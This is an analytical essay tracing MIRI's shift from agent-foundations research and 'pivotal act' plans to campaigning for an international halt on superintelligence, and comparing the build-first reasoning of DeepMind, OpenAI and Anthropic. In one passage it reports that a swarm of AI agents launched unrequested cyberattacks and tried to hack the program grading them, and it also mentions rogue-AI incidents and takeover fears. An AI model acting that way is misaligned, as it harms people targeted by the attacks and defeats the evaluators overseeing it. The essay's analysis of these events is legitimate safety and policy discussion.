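In October 2013, six months after MIRI committed to mathematics, Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei met its staff to discuss strategy. In the transcript Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of finding an AI project about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its machine safe. He said the builders would need to have worked with extreme care from the start. He thought existing projects came nowhere near the level of concern he had in mind, though the builders did not have to be in "MIRI's basement".

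MIRI was therefore developing a theory for a group that did not yet exist. Over the next ten years, it lost hope of finishing the theory in time and then asked governments to stop everyone from building advanced AI.

### Mathematics for an unknown builder

MIRI called its main programme "agent foundations". Its researchers wanted to know what it would mean for a machine to reason well and pursue a goal reliably when the machine is part of the world it reasons about and cannot finish every calculation.

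Their best-known result was "Logical Induction", which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues released in September 2016. The paper describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. For example, someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi should give each possible digit a probability of about 10%, and should change that after doing the calculation. The method treats probabilities as prices in a betting market, and sets them so that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. It is a theory of good reasoning, and is far too slow to use in a real AI.

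According to Timelines, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its technical research. In October 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine learning expert had reviewed the paper "Logical Induction" very favourably.

In July 2016, MIRI had announced a second programme, on making advanced machine-learning systems safe. This work was closer to the neural networks that companies were building. A year later, MIRI put most of it aside because two of the researchers had left and a third was on leave.

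### What remained of the plan to build first

MIRI published its strategy with its fundraising appeal at the end of 2017. A commenter later had an AI research tool compile a history of MIRI's plans, which quotes this document, and posted it under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). The plan ran backwards from the goal:

1. Humanity has to get through the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody could destroy the world with AI.
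2. Ending that period will take some powerful new technology.
3. AIs that each carry out a limited task can develop the technology.
4. Somebody therefore has to build a "minimal aligned AGI", with just enough ability for the job.
5. A sufficiently careful and capable project has to do this before anyone else builds something dangerous.

Yudkowsky called the decisive step a "pivotal act", meaning one large action that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world. The usual example was burning all the GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI, though this was a stand-in for the act he had in mind.

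This was the old build-first plan with much less for the AI to do. The Sysop of 2001 had to be good because it would have governed the Solar System forever, but the AI of 2017 would do one job and stop, so it only had to follow instructions without causing a disaster in the process. Commenters on Dai's essay date the change to between 2014 and 2016. MIRI still assumed that somebody would build a dangerous AI, that laws would not prevent it, and that a careful group therefore had to build AI first and use its lead to stop the others.

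The job itself was new, however. A machine that burns all the GPUs would halt AI development by force, much as a ban would by law. So by 2017 MIRI already wanted somebody to halt AI development, but it had so little faith in governments that it expected a small project with a powerful machine to do it.

Dai, who had argued since 2004 against the institute's plan to build AI, thinks the plan would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. A small team that works fast and in secret cannot get its ideas checked. Even in cryptography, where the whole field can examine published security proofs, people have discovered years later that a proof relied on a false assumption about what an attacker could do. An AI team would face a harder problem with fewer reviewers. He also pointed out that if an AI burned all the GPUs, people would start making new ones the next day. He thinks it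 was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell so far short, because if they had almost worked, MIRI itself might well have destroyed the world.

One commenter replied that a group can try to solve the problem and simply not build anything if it fails. This is roughly what MIRI did. But the plan depends on the group recognising its own failure, and Dai had argued from cryptography that experts often don't. Another commenter, who said he was partly playing devil's advocate, thought the faults Dai described were unavoidable. He thought somebody would eventually build superintelligence, and he did not expect an international project to do it any better than MIRI would have done in 2010.

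### Losing hope in research

In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research that involved much more programming, but said little about the details. In November 2018 it adopted a policy of keeping most new results private unless it had decided to release them. This fits the 2017 strategy, since a project that needs to stay ahead of others should not give its methods away. The policy also meant that outsiders could not check the work. MIRI listed this among the possible reasons its 2019 fundraiser brought in only about $601,000.

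In December 2020 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director since 2015, wrote that the effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. Because the research was private, outsiders could not tell whether the ideas were wrong or just slow to produce results.

By May 2021 MIRI had plenty of money but no plan it believed in. Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant to MIRI, $7.7 million over two years, in February 2020, and an anonymous donor gave cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million in May 2021. The institute could barely pay one person in 2003, when it did have a plan.

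Yudkowsky expressed his pessimism in increasingly stark terms. In late 2021 he wrote that he did not "see a way out through hard work alone". On April Fools' Day 2022 he announced, as MIRI's supposed new strategy, that humanity should try to die with a little more dignity. Readers could not tell how much he was joking, and in the comments on a later MIRI post a defender of its honesty still called the piece "needlessly confusing". That June he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. In it he still wrote that somebody had to carry out a pivotal act, though he no longer expected anyone to manage it.

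### Why MIRI turned to governments

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. His article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, explained the new direction in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* in January 2024.

MIRI would now prioritize policy and public communication over research. Its main goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood the subject far better and could keep such systems away from malicious or careless users. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the laws and technical tools to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

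Bourgon said the change came about because MIRI had lost more of its hope that anybody would solve alignment in time and had gained some hope that governments would act. OpenAI's GPT-4 had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. The public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader began by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

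MIRI did not think a halt was likely. Bourgon wrote that efforts to achieve one seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan seemed even less likely to work. Suppose a group gives research a 10% chance of success and a treaty 2%. If it later changes these estimates to 1% and 3%, it should switch to pursuing the treaty, even though the combined chance of success has fallen by about two thirds. MIRI published no such figures, but its reasoning followed this pattern.

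Some people inside and outside MIRI disagreed. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, argued in a footnote to the update that MIRI was better at research than at politics, and that technical evidence would persuade scientific advisers and AI companies more than public arguments that relied on philosophy. One reader thought it was too early to lose hope for alignment, because perhaps ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach, many of them with similar assumptions, and physics had looked similarly stuck just before Einstein. Another reader predicted that MIRI would fail at politics and only discourage researchers.

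In 2024 MIRI also parted with its agent foundations team. One reader of its June newsletter found this strange, arguing that the whole benefit of a pause is the research people do during it. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, believe that people are not yet clever enough to solve alignment and should not try. They want humanity to first make people more intelligent, for example by uploading them, and then let those people solve it. Yudkowsky had set this alternative aside in 2000 because he thought AI would arrive first, but a halt would give it time.

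### The book and the draft agreement

By 2025 MIRI had a detailed policy. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI: light regulation, a single American national project, a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects, and an off switch that leads to a coordinated halt. They preferred the halt, which MIRI later described as the only one of the four without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

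That September Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. The "it" in the title is superintelligence built with anything like present methods. In a note to the draft treaty on the book's website, they recommend against starting with smaller steps, such as preparing an off switch while research continues. They think the situation is already out of hand and may not become any clearer before it is too late.

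In November MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a fuller proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the computing used to train an AI, track the specialised chips, and check how their owners use them. They would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI.

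MIRI spent 2026 campaigning for a global halt. *Announcing* (2026), its update for the second quarter, reports an appeal in *The Hill* for the American government to lead one, six new papers on technical governance, and a daily news commentary called AI StopWatch. StopWatch also covers jobs, robots and privacy, because MIRI hopes that readers who come for these topics will listen to its views on extinction. In October MIRI updated a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI. In the autumn it wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun, citing a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, calls from AI executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and several incidents involving rogue AI.

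### Who "we" are now

In 2001, Yudkowsky objected to Joy that no "we" existed that could decide to give up AI. MIRI now has a candidate for that "we", a coalition whose members would agree to halt AI development. *The Coalition* (2025) compares this agreement to a military alliance between former rivals who face an urgent common threat. Britain and the Soviet Union formed such an alliance in 1941.

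The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate, but Germany had already attacked both countries, whereas governments would have to join MIRI's coalition because of a forecast. Yudkowsky had said he would need to see a planetwide ban on nuclear weapons before he believed in one on AI, and no such ban exists. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is also a weak precedent, because the main nuclear powers kept theirs, while MIRI's agreement would require the most from the United States and China, which lead in AI.

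Aaron Scher, the agreement's lead author, argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that they might, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. Grace had made the same argument. It can restrain a government only if that government believes it.

Some conditions have improved since 2001. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI. At the United Nations that month, several leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, but wanted practical measures to follow. A dialogue falls far short of an agreement in which each country inspects the other's data centres, and Scher and his colleagues,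 who proposed such an agreement, wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

### What inspectors could check

In 2001 Yudkowsky doubted that any inspector could tell whether an AI's programmers had made it Friendly. MIRI's agreement would avoid this problem by having inspectors measure how much computing a training run uses, which does not require a theory of what makes an AI good.

Such measurement is possible because companies made AI powerful by training neural networks on enormous numbers of chips, which Yudkowsky did not foresee. He had expected a small group to write a seed AI that would run on modest hardware. A critic who commented on MIRI's communications strategy cites this mistake as a reason to distrust him, complaining that he mocked neural networks and repeatedly played down the importance of computing power. The complaint is fair, but if his forecast had been right,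 the ban he now supports would be close to hopeless.

Governments can count chips and find large data centres, as Carlsmith argued, but it is harder to know what a chip is doing. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a finished model can run on far fewer. MIRI's governance team has therefore studied limiting how fast chips can pass data to one another, which would leave a data centre able to run existing models but poorly suited to training new ones. A cheat might respond by spreading a training run across many small sites, and in April 2026 the team published a study of how to detect this.

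The ban on research is the weakest part, because an idea for a better algorithm can be kept in a notebook and gives off no heat to detect. One reader of *Preventing covert ASI development in countries within our agreement* (2025) argued that few people know how to build the most advanced systems, and that social pressure and police work would keep most of them from joining an illegal project. That is plausible while the knowledge is rare, but it would mean watching a particular group of scientists for many years while more people learned what they know.

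### Falling compute needs

As Carlsmith warned, better algorithms would gradually undermine even perfect control of chips. Suppose an agreement limits training to 1/*k* of what some dangerous system needs today, and that the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year. The limit will stop protecting anyone after

*t* = log *k* / log *g* years

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated *g* at about 6. That month MIRI's governance team published an analysis suggesting that it might be 60 for "catch-up" progress, or matching an ability that somebody has already achieved. Both figures are higher than Carlsmith's. He used a halving every eight months, which makes *g* a little under 3.

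| Limit, as a share of what the dangerous system needs today | Time until it fails if *g* = 6 | Time until it fails if *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 15 months | 7 months |
| One hundredth | 2.6 years | 13 months |
| One millionth | 7.7 years | 3.4 years |

If the higher figure is right and the trend continues, a limit set at one-millionth of the danger point would fail in less time than most treaties take to negotiate. A halt that controlled only chips would therefore work for just a few years. This is the best technical objection to MIRI's proposal, and MIRI supplied some of the evidence for it.

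However, progress might not continue at these rates during a halt. The figures of 6 and 60 come from years when companies spent more on experiments than ever before and anyone behind could learn from the leaders' newest models. A halt would mean fewer experiments and no new models to copy. Nobody has measured *g* in those conditions. It would probably be lower, but an easily evaded ban on research might not lower it enough.

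MIRI accepts part of the objection. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) wrote in the July version of the agreement that it would be technically sufficient to hold back superintelligence "if implemented today", but that more capable AI or new methods could weaken it. Waiting would therefore make a limit harder to enforce. If a limit of 10^25 operations would be safe this year, then with *g* at 6 the equivalent limit next year is about 1.7 × 10^24, and inspectors would have to cover many more computers.

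### If one country refuses

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that a ban would fail if a single country stayed out. MIRI's governance team replied in *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025) that a coalition does not need every country to join if it controls the advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The coalition can refuse to supply a country outside the agreement and monitor how that country uses the chips it already has.

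This is convincing for a small or medium-sized country, which cannot make such chips itself. It does not help if China or the United States refuses. Each is too powerful for the other to coerce safely, and a coalition with neither would consist of countries that are behind in AI. A proposal that eva b posted on LessWrong would start without the superpowers. Middle-sized countries would form a group, stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside it, and refuse to buy AI services from them until staying out became too expensive. The group would have some leverage because the chip industry depends on suppliers in several countries, but it is unclear whether its members would accept the losses and the anger of two superpowers.

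Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that governments should be willing to enforce a ban by destroying a rogue data centre from the air, and should fear a war less than a breach of the ban. If an uncontrolled superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone, he is right, since even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. If the chance is 5%, bombing a nuclear power's data centre might well be the more dangerous choice. His case for enforcing a ban even at the risk of war therefore depends on a very high estimate of the danger from AI, just as his case for haste in 2000 depended on a very high estimate of the danger from nanotechnology.

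Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and proposes other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Separating uses would not satisfy MIRI, because a civilian superintelligence could escape control as easily as a military one.

### Would a halt favour the reckless?

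In 2001, Yudkowsky's best argument against a ban was that it would mostly restrain careful builders. Grace summarises a later version by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which AI safety campaigners mainly slow down the American companies that already care about safety.

MIRI now has an answer to the old objection that a partial ban would hold back careful builders but not careless ones. That answer was not available to him in 2001, when he believed that the careful builder knew how to make a superintelligence safe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement starts from the opposite belief, that catastrophe is the most likely result if "anyone, anywhere" builds one with present methods. If careful and careless builders would both kill everyone, it doesn't matter which of them a ban holds back. People who think that a leading company has, say, an even chance of success have no reason to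 accept this answer, and the objection is as strong for them as before.

Some people who share MIRI's fears would therefore prefer to slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence, but over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The two governments would need much the same inspections as for a halt, so they could set these up before deciding whether to slow down or stop. A slowdown is easier to win support for, and researchers could study increasingly capable systems as they went. It is also easier to cheat on, because inspectors have to tell permitted progress from forbidden. And it ends in superintelligence whether or not anyone has solved alignment.

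A halt also has to end somehow. Readers of *New report*, the LessWrong announcement of MIRI's agreement, argued about whether the agreement has an exit plan. One worried that a very sudden burst of progress might follow thirty years of halt. Another answered that a world able to choose its pace could choose to go slowly then, and that the agreement sets up an international body that can change its rules. But that body would have to judge when AI had become safe. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that officials could not do this, and MIRI still thinks so. Bourgon wrote that regulators might find it hard to tell when AI had become safe, and gave this as a reason to improve human minds instead, since anyone can see whether that has worked.

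That is the least convincing part of the plan. Readers of Bourgon's update pointed out that uploading looks many decades away, and that even a kind person who became vastly more powerful than everyone else might destroy them by accident. A commenter on Dai's essay doubted that cleverer people would help at all. He thought today's geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so a world with more of them might reach the same end sooner.

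### The opposition that did form

In 2001 Yudkowsky predicted that no well-informed opposition to AI would form. This was one reason he did not take relinquishment seriously, since a campaign that misunderstood the technology could do a lot of harm and achieve little.

He was wrong, and he became a leader of the opposition himself. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names some of its signatories. Geoffrey Hinton did as much as anyone to create modern neural networks, so at least some of the opposition is very well informed.

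Politicians have followed, and in September 2026 Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His office says that his bill with Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has made safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. The law firm Pinsent Masons doubted that the bill would make much progress. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports a similar bill in Britain.

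Sanders wants more than MIRI in one respect, because MIRI does not want the ban to be permanent. Bourgon wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. But the bill also falls short of what MIRI wants, because it would restrain only Americans until other countries joined, which is the kind of partial ban Yudkowsky warned about.

Some of the people building AI now ask for part of what MIRI wants. In a statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, founders and chief scientists at several leading companies ask the American government to support international tools "to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI that does AI research. Such tools would be close to MIRI's off switch, although the companies have not agreed to use it.

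### Does MIRI still think superintelligence is inevitable?

MIRI still believes that superintelligence will arrive soon unless states act together to prevent it, but it no longer claims that nobody can stop it. In its update for the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely "absent an international government effort" to suspend the most advanced AI research. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

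Not everyone around MIRI has gone that far. The devil's advocate on Dai's essay thought people should try to delay superintelligence, but that somebody would eventually build it and everyone would probably die. He fully accepted the 2000 premise that superintelligence was inevitable. MIRI itself expects, or at least hopes, that humanity will build superintelligence one day. On that view, only its timing and character are undecided, as the founders said, but governments would have to decide them rather than a small team of programmers.

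In 2001 Yudkowsky thought a worldwide ban practically impossible, and in 2024 Bourgon thought one very unlikely, so their estimates may not have been far apart. The value of trying changed much more. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected a failed ban to do harm, because it would delay Friendly AI while nanotechnology and faster chips kept advancing, and would give careless builders the lead. By 2024 MIRI no longer had a Friendly AI project to delay, nanotechnology no longer set a deadline, and MIRI thought no builder careful enough to deserve the lead. Even a small chance of a halt was therefore worth pursuing, whether or not superintelligence was probably coming anyway.

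## The same argument at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

MIRI no longer trusts anyone to build a superintelligence, but others continued to think that careful developers should build one first. Three of the leading AI companies were started by people who feared AI but decided to work on it anyway: DeepMind in London in 2010, OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015, and Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. The Singularity Institute influenced some of these founders. Others may have reached similar conclusions independently, since the argument will occur to almost anyone who fears a technology and has the skill to develop it.

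### DeepMind and its first investor

DeepMind has the closest personal ties to the institute. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, had worked for Ben Goertzel, who later became the institute's director of research. In 2008 the institute's Canadian affiliate gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his research on machine superintelligence. In August 2010 Legg and another founder, Demis Hassabis, spoke at the Singularity Summit. According to a 2021 article by Cade Metz in *The New York Times*, Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Peter Thiel at Thiel's house that year, and Thiel's firm then invested in their company.

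The institute helped DeepMind find money, but that doesn't mean it gave the founders their reasons. In an interview that Alexander Kruel posted on LessWrong in 2011, Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century. He put the chance that humanity would die out soon after such a machine appeared at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He agreed with the institute that AI was coming and might be fatal. But he had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that a group which insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably lose the race, and DeepMind did not wait for a theory of Friendliness.

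In 2022 Hassabis described on DeepMind's own podcast how he hoped to use a lead. When AI came close to a dangerous level, he said, it might be best to stop improving it and ask the world's best scientists and mathematicians to examine it, and perhaps even prove things about it. Yudkowsky had wanted the proof before anyone started building, while Hassabis would leave it until the end. His plan works only if the leader is far enough ahead to stop, or if everyone else stops too.

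Google bought DeepMind in 2014. This gave the company far more computing power, and it alarmed the people who went on to found OpenAI.

### OpenAI and "someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in an email that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces it.

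Altman stated three of the institute's four premises in three sentences. He did not say why he thought AI was unstoppable or how his group would make it safe. He objected to the technology's likely owner. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* has more of the message, in which he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would be paid as if they worked at a start-up.

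A month later Altman proposed that the new laboratory try to build general AI first, for the sake of "individual empowerment" (quoted in Tech Emails' list of court exhibits). Yudkowsky had also wanted to be first, but for nearly the opposite reason. He wanted a single superintelligence to control all later ones, whereas Altman thought the world would be safer if nobody had that much power. If Yudkowsky was right about the deck of cards, spreading powerful AI widely means turning over more cards.

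Unlike Yudkowsky, Altman also wanted regulation, though not immediately. In a June 2015 email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he suggested holding back a letter calling for regulation until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed.

The institute's ideas reached Altman at least partly through Bostrom, who had been on the Extropian list. Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Altman praised it on his blog three months before he wrote to Musk. In February 2023 Altman posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

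Altman should know why he started the company, but he wrote the post almost eight years later and was partly teasing a critic, since he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. The emails from 2015 confirm that he reasoned like the institute, but the claim that he learned to do so from Yudkowsky appears only in the later post.

Fear of DeepMind remained a motive at OpenAI. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, told Musk they shared his worry that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship". They cited the same danger as a reason not to let Musk control OpenAI.

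The nonprofit could not pay for such a race. OpenAI (2024) says it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, and that its leaders realised they would need far more. OpenAI took on investors, and so it needed products to sell.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, which the institute had done much to create. Jaan Tallinn, who had defended the institute to Karnofsky in 2011, led Anthropic's first funding round.

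Dario Amodei first appears in the institute's history alongside its critic Karnofsky. By his own account, he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medicine, and he was working on its risks by 2016. The two organisations are linked through a shared community and shared donors, but these links are not good evidence that Amodei took his argument from Yudkowsky.

The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika reposted a passage that describes Anthropic's work as a "calculated bet". According to the passage, if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier of AI development than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

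In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asserted the inevitability of powerful AI as strongly as Yudkowsky ever had. He thought it had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. If one company did not build it, others would almost as quickly, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Even a substantial slowdown seemed untenable to him.

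Eight months later, in September, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, which the companies call recursive self-improvement and which Yudkowsky had planned for his seed AI. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

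In his newest statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes stopping or pausing AI, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it is possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

That promise is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is "coming regardless". If others would build the same thing almost as quickly, one company's withdrawal would achieve little, so a company that relied on inevitability alone would have no reason to make such a promise. The promise makes sense only if Anthropic's case depends mostly on its ability to build a safe AI.

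Amodei also rejects the build-first plan. He writes that his strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", is not a matter of "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, which attracts recruits who care about it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few do, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

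### How the four premises changed

| | Singularity Institute, 2001 | DeepMind's founders | Altman, 2015 | Amodei, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is coming anyway** | Superintelligence, if civilisation lasts | Human-level AI, perhaps by 2028 | General AI, probably from Google | Powerful AI from several companies and countries |
| **Why stopping fails** | Better hardware eventually lets a lone hacker succeed | Most researchers dismiss the danger | He gave no reason | Authoritarian states would continue |
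| **What being first achieves** | One AI prevents all later disasters | Time to examine the system before going further | No single company owns the technology | Other companies copy good practices |
| **How safe the builder's AI will be** | Safe, if the theory of Friendliness is right | Very uncertain | Uncertain, with safety as a requirement | Very small risk, with the right choices |

The reason for thinking that AI cannot be stopped is much narrower than it was when Yudkowsky worried about everyone who might ever own a computer. Amodei worries mostly about authoritarian governments, above all China's, and a government can sign an agreement. He wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on AI safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips.

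How much time democracies could gain without China is easy to work out. Suppose they lead by *L* months and slow to a fraction *f* of full speed, while China continues at full speed. China catches up after *T* months, when

*T* = *L* + *f* × *T*

Suppose the leaders slow to a fraction *f* of their usual speed, and rivals who keep their pace catch up after *T* months. The leaders make *f* × *T* months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain *T* − *f* × *T* months for safety work, which equals their original lead, *L*, however much they slow down. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If the true lead is near the 93 days that separated the best closed model from China's best downloadable one, democracies acting alone could gain only about three months before losing their lead. The lead may be longer if private models are counted, and Chinese developers who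 copy American ones would slow down too. But gaining a year or two probably requires either an agreement or export controls that slow China greatly.

The third premise has changed most. The institute's plan depended on a hard takeoff and a single winner, which Hanson thought very unlikely. A race to the top can work with several companies close together, as they are now. But it achieves less, because a good practice reduces the danger only from companies that adopt it. If one careless developer could destroy the world, nearly every capable developer would have to copy the leader. Yudkowsky would have called that a unanimous or at best a majority strategy, and he distrusted both kinds.

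It is also unclear how far ahead a company has to be to set an example. Anthropic said in the autumn that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded in October that the company could have handled this better, and in November he added in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. If so, Anthropic could slow down and lose only part of its influence.

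Amodei is confident about safety because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. It surely does, but that doesn't show that the best available choices are good enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's leading safety researchers, is less confident than Amodei. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that he put the risk of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, although he judged present models low-risk. His figure covers the whole industry, so Anthropic's part of the danger might be smaller.

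### A prediction that helps to make itself true

Thiel's investment helped start DeepMind, and Google's ownership of DeepMind gave Altman his reason to start OpenAI. People dissatisfied with OpenAI then founded Anthropic. The founders of each new company could point to the last one as evidence that AI was coming anyway, and each company brought more able people and more money into the field. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

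One objection is that the argument is self-fulfilling. To say AI is "coming regardless" is to assume that the speed and number of other developers are fixed, but a new competitor can change both. Amodei partly accepts this objection, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Whether a careful company should enter then depends on several effects at once. Let *p* be the chance that its AI turns out to be the one that matters, and *g* the number of percentage points by which that AI would be safer than a rival's. Let *b* be the risk it removes from everybody's AI by improving the industry's standards, and *a* the risk it adds to everybody's by making the race faster. Entering reduces the total risk when

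*p* × *g* + *b* > *a*

If a company has a one in four chance of building the AI that matters, and its AI would be 10 points safer, the first term is 2.5 points. If the extra haste adds 4 points of risk, the company has to remove more than 1.5 points through its influence on others to reduce the risk overall. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Yudkowsky's 2001 plan did not depend on *b*, because he hoped for a large *p* and a very large *g*, whereas Amodei's race to the top depends heavily on it.

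The best-known example of a speed-up is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and within five months Google had merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Anthropic already had a chatbot in the summer of 2022 but had chosen not to release it, partly for fear of starting a race. That decision delayed the race by a few months at most. This supports the claim that others will go ahead if one company holds back, but OpenAI, the company that went ahead, had also set out to develop AI carefully.

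Fatalism can affect individuals too. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, described to *Time* an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his former colleagues. They had accepted that the race was happening, so they tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought things might well get out of control. Each of them may have been right that leaving would change little, but if they all reason this way, companies can keep hiring the people they need for a race that many of those people would rather not have.

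Karpf (2026) rejects the premise in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He thinks technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation can change what makes money. This is a good reason to think laws could change the kind of AI that companies build, but a weaker reason to think one country's laws could prevent superintelligence, because they don't bind its rivals.

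### What if the careful company stopped?

Companies reply that if they abstained, worse developers would lead the field. Amodei writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". If a careful company closed, its researchers, customers and chips would go elsewhere, many of them to its rivals. That would offset some of the benefit of closing, but losing a company worth over a trillion dollars would almost certainly slow the field at least a little.

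*A frontier AI company should shut down* addresses the related worry that the most safety-conscious company could do no more safety research if it shut down. The essay argues that this loss would be worth it because company research is doing little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. It also suggests a less wasteful way to stop, in which the company spends its whole budget on safety research and global coordination until the money runs out. It rejects the usual reply that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models, arguing that many kinds of research don't require them.

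That objection is only partly convincing. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have been nearly useless because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If he is right, somebody has to build fairly capable models before much of the safety work can begin. But this only justifies building models good enough to study, which he says the industry now has. By September, he too no longer thought it justified building the next ones as fast as possible.

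### Have they raised the industry's standards?

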